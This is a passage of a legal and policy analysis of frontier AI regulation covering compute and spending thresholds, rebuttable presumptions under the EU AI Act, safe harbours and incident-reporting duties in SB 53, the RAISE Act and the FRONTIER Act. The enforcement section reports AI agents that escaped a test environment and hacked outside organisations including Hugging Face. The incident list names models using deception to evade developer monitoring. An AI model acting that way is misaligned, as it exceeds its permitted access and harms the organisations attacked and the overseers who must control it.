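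These figures may change. According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees. In September, the page still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### Compute as a first filter

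Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding models that deserve a closer look, but should not determine which safeguards a model needs. Arnold and Bernardo similarly called compute an excellent initial filter and recommended following it with capability tests.

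Compute thresholds are appealing largely because a developer can calculate compute in advance. For example, 30,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days. A company has to reserve the chips and budget for the electricity before it starts, so it will usually know whether the model will cross the threshold. Officials can check the company's figure against the number of chips and the length of the run, without judging what the model can do. Because compute can be calculated early, the FRONTIER Act can cover any company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so a company can come under the law before its model exists.

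Training compute is also fairly hard to game, because a developer that cuts it substantially will often get a weaker model. Arnold and Bernardo acknowledged that companies increasingly improve results through inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers a question. But they pointed out that for any fixed amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute still tends to perform better. The models trained with the most compute are also the most likely to reach many users in new settings and to show unexpected abilities.

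The 10^26 threshold measures compute, not danger, so it can cover harmless models. How much that matters depends largely on what the law requires of the developers it covers. Mistakenly including a harmless model wastes some staff time if the developer only has to publish a report, but it could deprive users of the model for months if the developer has to wait for a licence. The argument for using compute as a filter therefore supports attaching light duties to it and using better evidence to decide on heavy ones.

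### Where compute misses the danger

Hooker objected to compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, added that no finding in machine learning research identified models trained with more than 10^26 operations as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047's supporters had mostly defended the figure as a rough way of covering the generation of models after GPT-4.

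In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and its results improved with more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at those subjects, though Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

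Arnold and Bernardo's reply about fixed inference compute is correct but does not fully answer this problem, because attackers and customers can change how much inference compute they use. Someone who gives a small model ten times as long to think may get better answers than someone who uses a large model briefly. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar difficulty when they asked whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one full-sized model merely because each took less compute to train.

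Developers have also shifted more compute into post-training, which refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training once took about 1 percent of training compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. That share can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If the first stage uses 9 × 10^25 operations, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 when post-training makes up 1 percent of it and 1.1 × 10^26 at 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages, but even a full count will understate a model's capability if newer methods produce more capability from each operation.

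Distillation leaves a larger gap. Maldonado noted that a developer can use the outputs of a very capable model to train a small one that inherits much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute behind a "preceding foundation model" when a developer modifies that model. A distilled model is usually a separate model, so the larger model's compute probably would not count. New York's original text dealt with distillation directly, but the amended act does not.

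A drafter who keeps compute as the trigger also has to say which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed several unsettled cases. Many developers train models on text generated by other models, and a statute could count or ignore the compute used to generate it. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so the statute would also have to say whether the repeated work counts. A model that keeps learning after release might eventually cross the threshold through ordinary use. Each question has a workable answer, but states could choose different answers, and companies could arrange their training to suit the rules. Regulators would then have to audit training records in detail, and compute would lose part of its advantage of being easy to check.

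More models cross the compute threshold every year. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She objects that a category meant for a handful of systems would then impose audits and reporting on many developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. But one company can release a dozen models, so the number of developers will grow more slowly. The FRONTIER Act's financial tests would also keep smaller developers out of the upper tiers. They would still have to file a report for each new model, and officials would have to read more reports to find the important ones.

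### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that coverage depend mainly on the company. In their sample text, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offered the figure as an illustration and left open whether the duties should be light or as intensive as those for nuclear power.

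One of their reasons is that some serious risks come from a company's conduct and have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two of its models might also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a capable autonomous agent might lack sensitive knowledge about biological weapons that a much weaker model at the same company has. If the law covers only models above a compute threshold, officials may never ask about the weaker one.

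One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is based on a comparison with banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. American law can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Companies also change their AI models constantly by adjusting them, combining them and connecting them to other software, and it is hard to say when an altered model has become a new one. A company-based law could avoid that question by requiring disclosures at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to add substantial risk.

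Spending and revenue are easier to establish than a model's abilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would work out its tier on the first day of each month from its previous 36 months of accounts. A newly funded company could therefore still be in the lowest tier when it begins its first very large training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample reduces this lag by including planned spending, but an official would then have to judge the company's plans.

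Companies could try to divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier, and pointed to existing doctrines in corporate, labour and banking law that treat related companies as one. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' spending, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would omit a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court might well interpret the phrase more sensibly, but the wording would be easy to fix before the bill passes. The definition of AI spending also includes security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could trigger heavier duties by testing its models more thoroughly.

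A developer's spending is a better guide to whether it can afford to comply than to how dangerous its models are. A high spending threshold spares start-ups compliance costs that a large company could easily absorb, and it saves scarce government expertise for the biggest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted a sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that not every AI developer "should be regulated the same way". But by Shavell's reasoning, liability fails to restrain a poor company with a dangerous model, and its victims would have the least chance of compensation.

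Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They thought it would still be necessary for the largest developers, whose models would pose distinctive risks. They admitted they had no very good answer for the rest. They suggested investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, and warned that strict controls on who may possess capable models could seriously threaten personal liberty.

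Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds to company-level ones, at least for now, because they thought compute better combined clarity, ease of checking and a connection to risk. The disagreement depends partly on whether the most dangerous abilities will remain with the companies that spend the most. If they do, a spending test will cover nearly every company that has them and will need less adjustment. But neither a high spending threshold nor a high compute threshold will cover a small company that can obtain those abilities by distilling someone else's model.

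### Testing for capability

Regulating dangerous capabilities directly might be better. A law could apply to any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, regardless of how much it cost to train. Such a threshold would be tied most closely to the danger and could remain valid as training methods change. Some developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies.

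A law triggered only by capability has a serious defect, though. Someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the developers whose models most need testing may not yet be required to do any. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that such a law would give companies a reason not to investigate their own models, since discovering that a model met the threshold would bring new duties. Wasil found the same incentive in rules that wait for someone else to prove danger. A model's abilities are also hardest to establish during training, when some dangers may already arise.

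Using two thresholds in sequence removes much of the difficulty. Compute or spending can trigger a duty to run specified tests, and the results can trigger the more expensive duties. The developer can then know in advance whether it bears the burden of production, and it cannot avoid the consequences of a dangerous result by declining to test. Developers of harmless models above the first threshold still have to pay for the tests. Dangerous models below it are still exempt, so the threshold has to be low enough to cover them and the tests cheap enough to justify the extra coverage.

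A law can also define capability relative to other models. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes with the technology. A relative definition keeps the regulated group small as the field improves. But a model that could help with a biological attack still can after better models appear, and by then many more people may have access to it. A relative test is useful for finding new dangers, but a law meant to address a known danger also needs a fixed capability threshold.

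### Who has to justify moving the line

Any numerical threshold will become inaccurate. Arnold and Bernardo expected this by default, and said a threshold could become too broad, too narrow, or both at once. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of harmless models will exceed a compute threshold. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may need less compute and fall below it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gave the same warning about efficiency. A law therefore has to specify who may change the threshold and what they must show before doing so.

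Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would allow a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not to lower any of them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised this restriction and doubted that the new office would have the resources to do its work well. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation was published.

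The criteria for setting the thresholds direct the Under Secretary to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances will sometimes be a reason to lower a threshold, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower one.

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 2 × 10^26 operations to reach, and the amount halves every year. After three years, a developer could reach it with 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the bill's 10^26 threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips might have brought a hundred harmless models above the threshold. The Under Secretary could exempt those models by raising the threshold to 10^27, but the dangerous model would remain exempt, and any dangerous model trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would become exempt too. The power to raise the threshold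 can therefore correct over-coverage, sometimes by increasing under-coverage, but it can't correct under-coverage.

This arrangement sets very different burdens of proof for correcting the two errors. To correct over-coverage, the regulator proposes a rule, invites comments and explains why the higher figure is better. To correct under-coverage, someone has to persuade both houses of Congress to pass a new statute and the president not to veto it. In the meantime, third parties bear the risk from models that the rules don't cover. The spending thresholds have the same problem, since a dangerous model may become so cheap to develop that its developer never spends $1 billion.

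Legislators may reasonably want the restriction because they fear that an agency able to lower the threshold would gradually extend a law about catastrophes to ordinary chatbots. Companies also need to plan, and an agency may lack the expertise to choose a better figure. Arnold and Bernardo considered these objections and thought a statute could meet them while still letting an agency raise or lower the threshold. The statute could name a competent agency, fund it properly, and require notice, public comment and reviews on a predictable schedule. It could also limit the agency's discretion with a purpose clause, for example one confining updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain and those that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm.

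Laws and bills differ in how much power they give officials to change thresholds. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the thresholds through a delegated act, which does not require new legislation. California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, so the legislature still has to make any change. The final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates except an adjustment for inflation.

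As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act could let the Under Secretary lower the threshold but require more proof first. The Under Secretary might have to show that a specific group of models below the threshold adds materially to a catastrophic risk, and that lighter measures would not be enough. Arnold and Bernardo suggested a similar test for extending a law to open-source models it had previously exempted. The burden of proof would still favour developers, but an official with good evidence could lower the threshold without waiting for Congress.

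Exemptions can also correct over-coverage one model at a time, without raising the threshold for everyone. Arnold and Bernardo proposed them for models that had fallen out of use, or that had been available for months without materially contributing to the risk in question. If the developer has to apply with evidence, it carries the burden of production, which is reasonable because it holds the records of how people have used the model. If the exemption is automatic after a fixed period, the regulator has to notice the danger and object in time.

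## Writing a presumption that can be rebutted

An exemption that a developer can get only by providing evidence works much like a rebuttable presumption. The law treats every model above a threshold as risky enough to regulate, and the developer has to pay for the evidence that its model is an exception.

### The parts of a presumption

A standard example from ordinary lawsuits is California's presumption that a correctly addressed and posted letter arrived. The party relying on the presumption must still prove the basic fact, which is that the letter was correctly addressed and posted. The court then presumes that it arrived, which is the presumed fact. The other side can rebut the presumption with evidence, for instance by testifying that the letter never came, and the court decides whether that evidence is good enough.

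Someone drafting a presumption for AI models likewise has to choose the basic fact, the presumed fact, the evidence that displaces it, who judges that evidence, and what happens while a rebuttal is pending. The last choice hardly matters in the letter example, because nothing changes until the court rules. But a regulator may take months to consider a rebuttal, and the developer needs to know whether it must comply with the duties, or keep the model off the market, during that time.

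Like any threshold, the basic fact should be easy to check and a fairly good sign of the presumed fact. A weaker sign may be acceptable if rebutting the presumption takes little time or money and missing a danger would be very harmful.

### What a rebuttal has to achieve

Lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about what it takes to rebut a presumption. James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century Harvard professor, thought that a presumption shifts only the burden of production, so it disappears once the other side offers evidence that could support the opposite finding. Edmund Morgan, a later Harvard professor, thought this made presumptions too easy to rebut. He wanted them to shift the burden of persuasion as well, so that the other side has to show that the presumed fact is probably untrue.

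American federal courts follow Thayer's approach by default in civil cases, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. California's Evidence Code uses both approaches. A presumption there shifts the burden of production if it only helps the court decide the case, and the burden of persuasion if it also serves another public policy.

Suppose a law presumes that every model above a compute threshold has a dangerous capability. A developer submits test results, and the official reviewing them puts the probability of the capability at 40 percent. On Thayer's reading, the test results end the presumption. The official must then show that the model more likely than not has the capability, and 40 percent is too low. On Morgan's reading, the developer must prove that the capability is absent, and the result depends on the standard of proof. The developer has shown a 60 percent probability of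 absence, so it loses if the standard is 75 percent but wins if the standard is more likely than not, as it would on Thayer's reading.

Thayer's reading suits a law meant mainly to get information from developers, because the presumption disappears once they have supplied it. But a developer could remove the presumption with a respectable-looking test that would seldom detect the capability. The state would then have to find better evidence, with less access to the model than the developer has. Morgan's reading makes more sense when wrongly releasing a model would do far more harm than wrongly restraining one.

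### The EU's classification procedure

The EU's AI Act contains the best-developed presumption for frontier models. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, Article 53 requires every provider to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 55* also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack, and test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The presumption determines which providers owe these extra duties, but does not prevent anyone from releasing a model.

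The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities (the presumed fact) if its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP (the basic fact). High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model that has them counts as posing systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so the two weeks may run out before the model exists. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

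With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly recommend details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. As the field advances, it becomes easier to argue that a model of a given size is not among the most advanced, so a provider whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP has a better case in late 2026 than it would have had a year earlier.

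Under the guidelines, a provider cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. Article 55 exists to make providers of powerful models maintain safeguards. If having them were grounds for exemption, a company could describe its safeguards, escape the duty to maintain them, and then drop them.

The Commission judges the arguments, but before rejecting them it must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. The provider must comply with the extra duties until the Commission tells it that the rebuttal has succeeded. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. This arrangement protects third parties while the question is open and makes the provider bear the consequences of delay. Users lose little, because they can use the model in the meantime.

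The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must then justify the designation itself, using criteria in an annex to the Act. From six months after designation, the provider may request a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons, and it may ask again six months after a refusal. Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models, with no express equivalent for a company whose model fell under the compute presumption and has since become ordinary.

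No provider appears to have announced an attempt at rebuttal. Leading developers have a commercial reason to avoid one, since they would have to argue that their model is inferior to its rivals. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks amended passages, and it marks none in Articles 51 or 52.

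### The presumption of conformity

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, a second presumption can help its provider. Under *Article 55*, a provider that complies with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) gains a presumption of conformity, so officials assume it has met the duties the standard covers. A cybersecurity standard, for example, would create no presumption about the quality of the provider's model tests.

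Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. This is a weaker advantage, because signing the code creates no presumption of conformity. In its guidelines, the Commission describes the code as a straightforward way to show compliance and promises to focus on checking whether signatories keep to it. Adherence may also reduce a fine. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of the code for the duties in that chapter.

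A company that has neither signed the code nor followed a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's, and warn that the company may receive more requests for information and model access. The European Commission says non-signatories should submit their compliance plans. Such a company has broken no rule by staying out, but it must produce more evidence and bears more of the risk that officials will find that evidence inadequate.

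### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* shows that compliance was uneven at the start, even with the basic duty to publish a training summary.

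*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

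*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

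Any case may depend on whether the Act covers research at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a matching exclusion in Article 2(8). Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on the incidents because they happened during tests. If they are right, the size of the training run is irrelevant, because the compute presumption applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

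The answer may differ between models. The exclusion's wording refers to the period before release, so it does not cover tests of a model the company had already released. It is harder to say whether it covers a model that never left the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident, and argues that companies cannot assume such models are exempt.

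The Act and its guidance offer some support for that view. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as the same model, so the provider's duties for a released model could also cover an internal version of it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also explains that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models, but the passage concerns models that a provider has built into a system it offers or puts into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identified four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment and singled out the research exclusion as a particularly complex objection.

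The Commission seems to have a good case where a model was released and an uncertain one where it existed only for research. The exclusion also does not specify who must prove a model's purpose, though the developer has the records.

### Presumptions in the developer's favour

American proposals have used presumptions and safe harbours to reward developers for accepting outside checks. Dean Ball made one such proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety standards. A developer could choose to have one of these organisations certify and regularly audit it. In return, the developer would not have to pay damages when others misused its models to cause harm, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The organisation could withdraw the certificate, and the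 government could revoke the licence of an organisation that ignored violations.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. In one version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

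A victim of a misused model who proves only ordinary carelessness by the developer would lose under Ball's safe harbour but could still win under a presumption of reasonable care. In an ordinary negligence case the victim already has to prove a lack of care, so a presumption that only put the burden of persuasion on the victim would formally change nothing. It would matter more if the statute required clear and convincing evidence to rebut it, or if jurors gave the certificate more weight than it deserved.

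The hypothetical release from earlier shows when a safe harbour is worth offering. Under ordinary liability, the developer would pay at most about $22 million for the test. If certification required the test, forbade the release of a flagged model and removed all liability, the developer would pay up to about $30 million. If the test cost $25 million, the safe harbour would therefore get the model tested and reduce the victims' expected loss from $360 million to $80 million. At the original price of $10 million, the developer would run the test anyway, and the safe harbour would only raise the victims' expected loss from $72 million to $80 million.

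Those figures assume a strict certifier. A rival might offer the same certificate after a $1 million review that every model passes. The developer's expected cost would be $1 million with the lenient certifier and about $20 million with the strict one, even at the lower test price. If the developer chose the lenient one, the victims' expected loss would be $400 million, which is worse for them than no certification system.

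Ball's answer is for the government to supervise certifiers and revoke licences when necessary. That gives certifiers something to lose, but accidents would be a slow way to find the lenient ones. If each model had a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and a certifier approved ten without any real test, there would still be an 82 percent chance that all ten were safe. The government would need to repeat some of the tests itself, which takes much of the expertise that private certification was supposed to supply. Supporters can also argue that competing certifiers will improve their tests faster than a single agency would. This is plausible if developers' customers care about strictness, but most potential victims are not customers.

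Another objection is that the victim has to rebut the presumption without knowing what the certifier examined. A defender of SB 813's approach could reply that certification creates records, and that a victim with access to them would know more than one suing an uncertified developer. The reply works only if the law gives victims that access. A drafter could make the presumption apply only when victims can see the records, and only to the dangers the certifier tested for.

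### Faults in the drafting

A presumption can fail because nobody knows what would rebut it. One sign of this problem is that the statute and the official guidance word the test differently. Under Article 52, the Commission must reject a provider's arguments when they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has failed to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. Read literally, the article requires both conditions. A provider with serious, well-documented arguments that fall short of a demonstration meets only one of them, and the article does not specify the result. Under the guidelines, the test is whether arguments about a model's capabilities are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. That seems to require less than a demonstration, though "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious. A provider whose evidence pointed 60 to 40 in its favour could not predict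 the outcome. A clause requiring the provider to show that high-impact capabilities are more likely absent than present would remove this uncertainty.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission but sets the Commission no time limit for judging a rebuttal. A long delay can therefore make the presumption impossible to rebut in practice, even if the Commission never rejects an argument. Suppose the extra duties cost €10 million a year, the model will be on sale for two years, and a rebuttal has a 40 percent chance of success. The rebuttal is worth €8 million to the provider if the Commission decides immediately, €4 million if it takes a year, and nothing if it takes two.

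The drafter also has to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the rebuttal then succeeds automatically, third parties bear the risk created by an overworked agency. If it fails automatically, the provider at least has a decision it can challenge in court. Automatic failure is safer where the possible harm is severe, if the court can act quickly.

The most serious fault in a presumption is to rest it on a basic fact that the developer controls. In the EU, providers estimate their own compute, and a provider whose estimate falls just below 10^25 FLOP has nothing to notify. Officials should be suspicious if many models are reported just under the threshold. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several civil society groups complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute and test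 results. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

A certificate has a similar weakness, because the developer chooses the certifier and supplies much of the material the certifier reviews. A statute can require the developer to prove that the model in use is the one the certifier examined, and it can remove the presumption if the developer held back a test result it knew about.

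## Notification duties: making developers produce evidence without proving safety

A notification duty shifts the burden of production to the developer but leaves the burden of persuasion with the state. The developer must hand over certain information by a deadline, and may then proceed unless the state has separate legal grounds to stop it. Unlike a rebuttable presumption, the duty doesn't require an official or a court to decide whether the developer's evidence is good enough.

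Under a notification duty, the company whose tests on biological attacks were inconclusive would have to report the volunteers' results, but it could release the model the same day. An official alarmed by the results would need another law to restrict the model, and would have to meet that law's standard of proof.

### What reporting can change by itself

A duty to test and report can still do a lot of good. In the invented release, a developer whose victims could sue successfully only half the time would skip the $10 million test, because testing would raise its expected cost by about $4 million. But if the law required the test, the developer would probably hold back a flagged model without any order from the state. A flagged model has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would cost the developer about $140 million in expected damages, compared with $86 million for holding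 it back. The duty would lower the total expected loss from $400 million to $129 million, including $39 million for safe models that the test wrongly flags.

That result depends on liability. If victims could sue successfully less than about 30 percent of the time, the developer would release even a flagged model, and officials would receive the bad result but would have no power to act on it.

Whether a notification duty produces evidence also depends on whether the law requires testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warned that if a company must report its risk assessments but the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. California's law has this weakness in its rule on internal use, which requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk.

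Supporters of notification also value it as preparation for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. This is a good argument for notification as a first step, provided the information reaches someone who can use it.

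### Choosing the trigger

A drafter has to decide which event triggers notice, and the earliest practical one is training. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national security, to make companies report their plans for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their protections against theft of the resulting models, and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rule. Notice of training, which the EU also requires for models above its threshold, gives officials time to prepare, but a company that has barely started training can't report what the model will be able to do.

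Developers have much more to report by the time they release a model. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces such risks, but the law doesn't set a level of safety that the model has to reach.

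California's report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same words. Neither imposes a waiting period, so an outside expert who finds a serious mistake in the report will usually find it after the public already has the model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government review before release. A developer with worrying results can decline the review, so the order doesn't place a burden of production on anyone.

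Models can also be dangerous before release. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act contains a similar duty, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must agree to any different schedule.

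The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register by filing a statement each year that names their owners and contacts. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without one. This differs from a licence because the developer only has to file the statement and pay a fee, and the section gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete filing because a model looks dangerous. New York's RAISE Act has a comparable rule for large developers that operate in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

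The last common trigger is an incident. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage
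- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Arnold and Llerena point out that the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. The FRONTIER Act keeps the general scheme but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but not under California's law, even though responding to the theft might be the last chance to prevent a disaster.

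### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | FRONTIER Act, section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large developers, before operating in New York | Large developers, every year |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2028 |
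| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and under the federal bill, the 72 hours run from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred. A company that is still investigating could say for weeks that it has not discovered a critical safety incident, but it would be harder to deny that it had reason to believe one had occurred. "Reasonable belief" is in effect a low standard of proof for the duty to report, which makes sense because a false alarm does so little harm.

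Early incident reports contain few details, but waiting for a fuller account makes the report too late to help, so the EU's code of practice requires several reports. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), companies that have signed the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that includes a root cause analysis. California requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

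Most of this information stays with the government. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised totals. In New York, the Department of Financial Services receives the incident reports and may share them with other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says these reports are also exempt from public disclosure. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But a company whose systems have the same flaw may never learn of it unless officials warn it.

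Developers may also redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets. Under SB 53, the developer must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also have to send the full version to the Under Secretary, who could check whether a passage redacted as a trade secret really was one. This would be a considerable improvement and would take the developer little extra work.

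Notification is of little use if developers can lie. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The FRONTIER Act forbids misstatements only in the report on a new model, and only if the developer makes them "knowingly". To win a case under this federal rule, the government would have to prove what people at the company knew, which usually requires emails or a witness.

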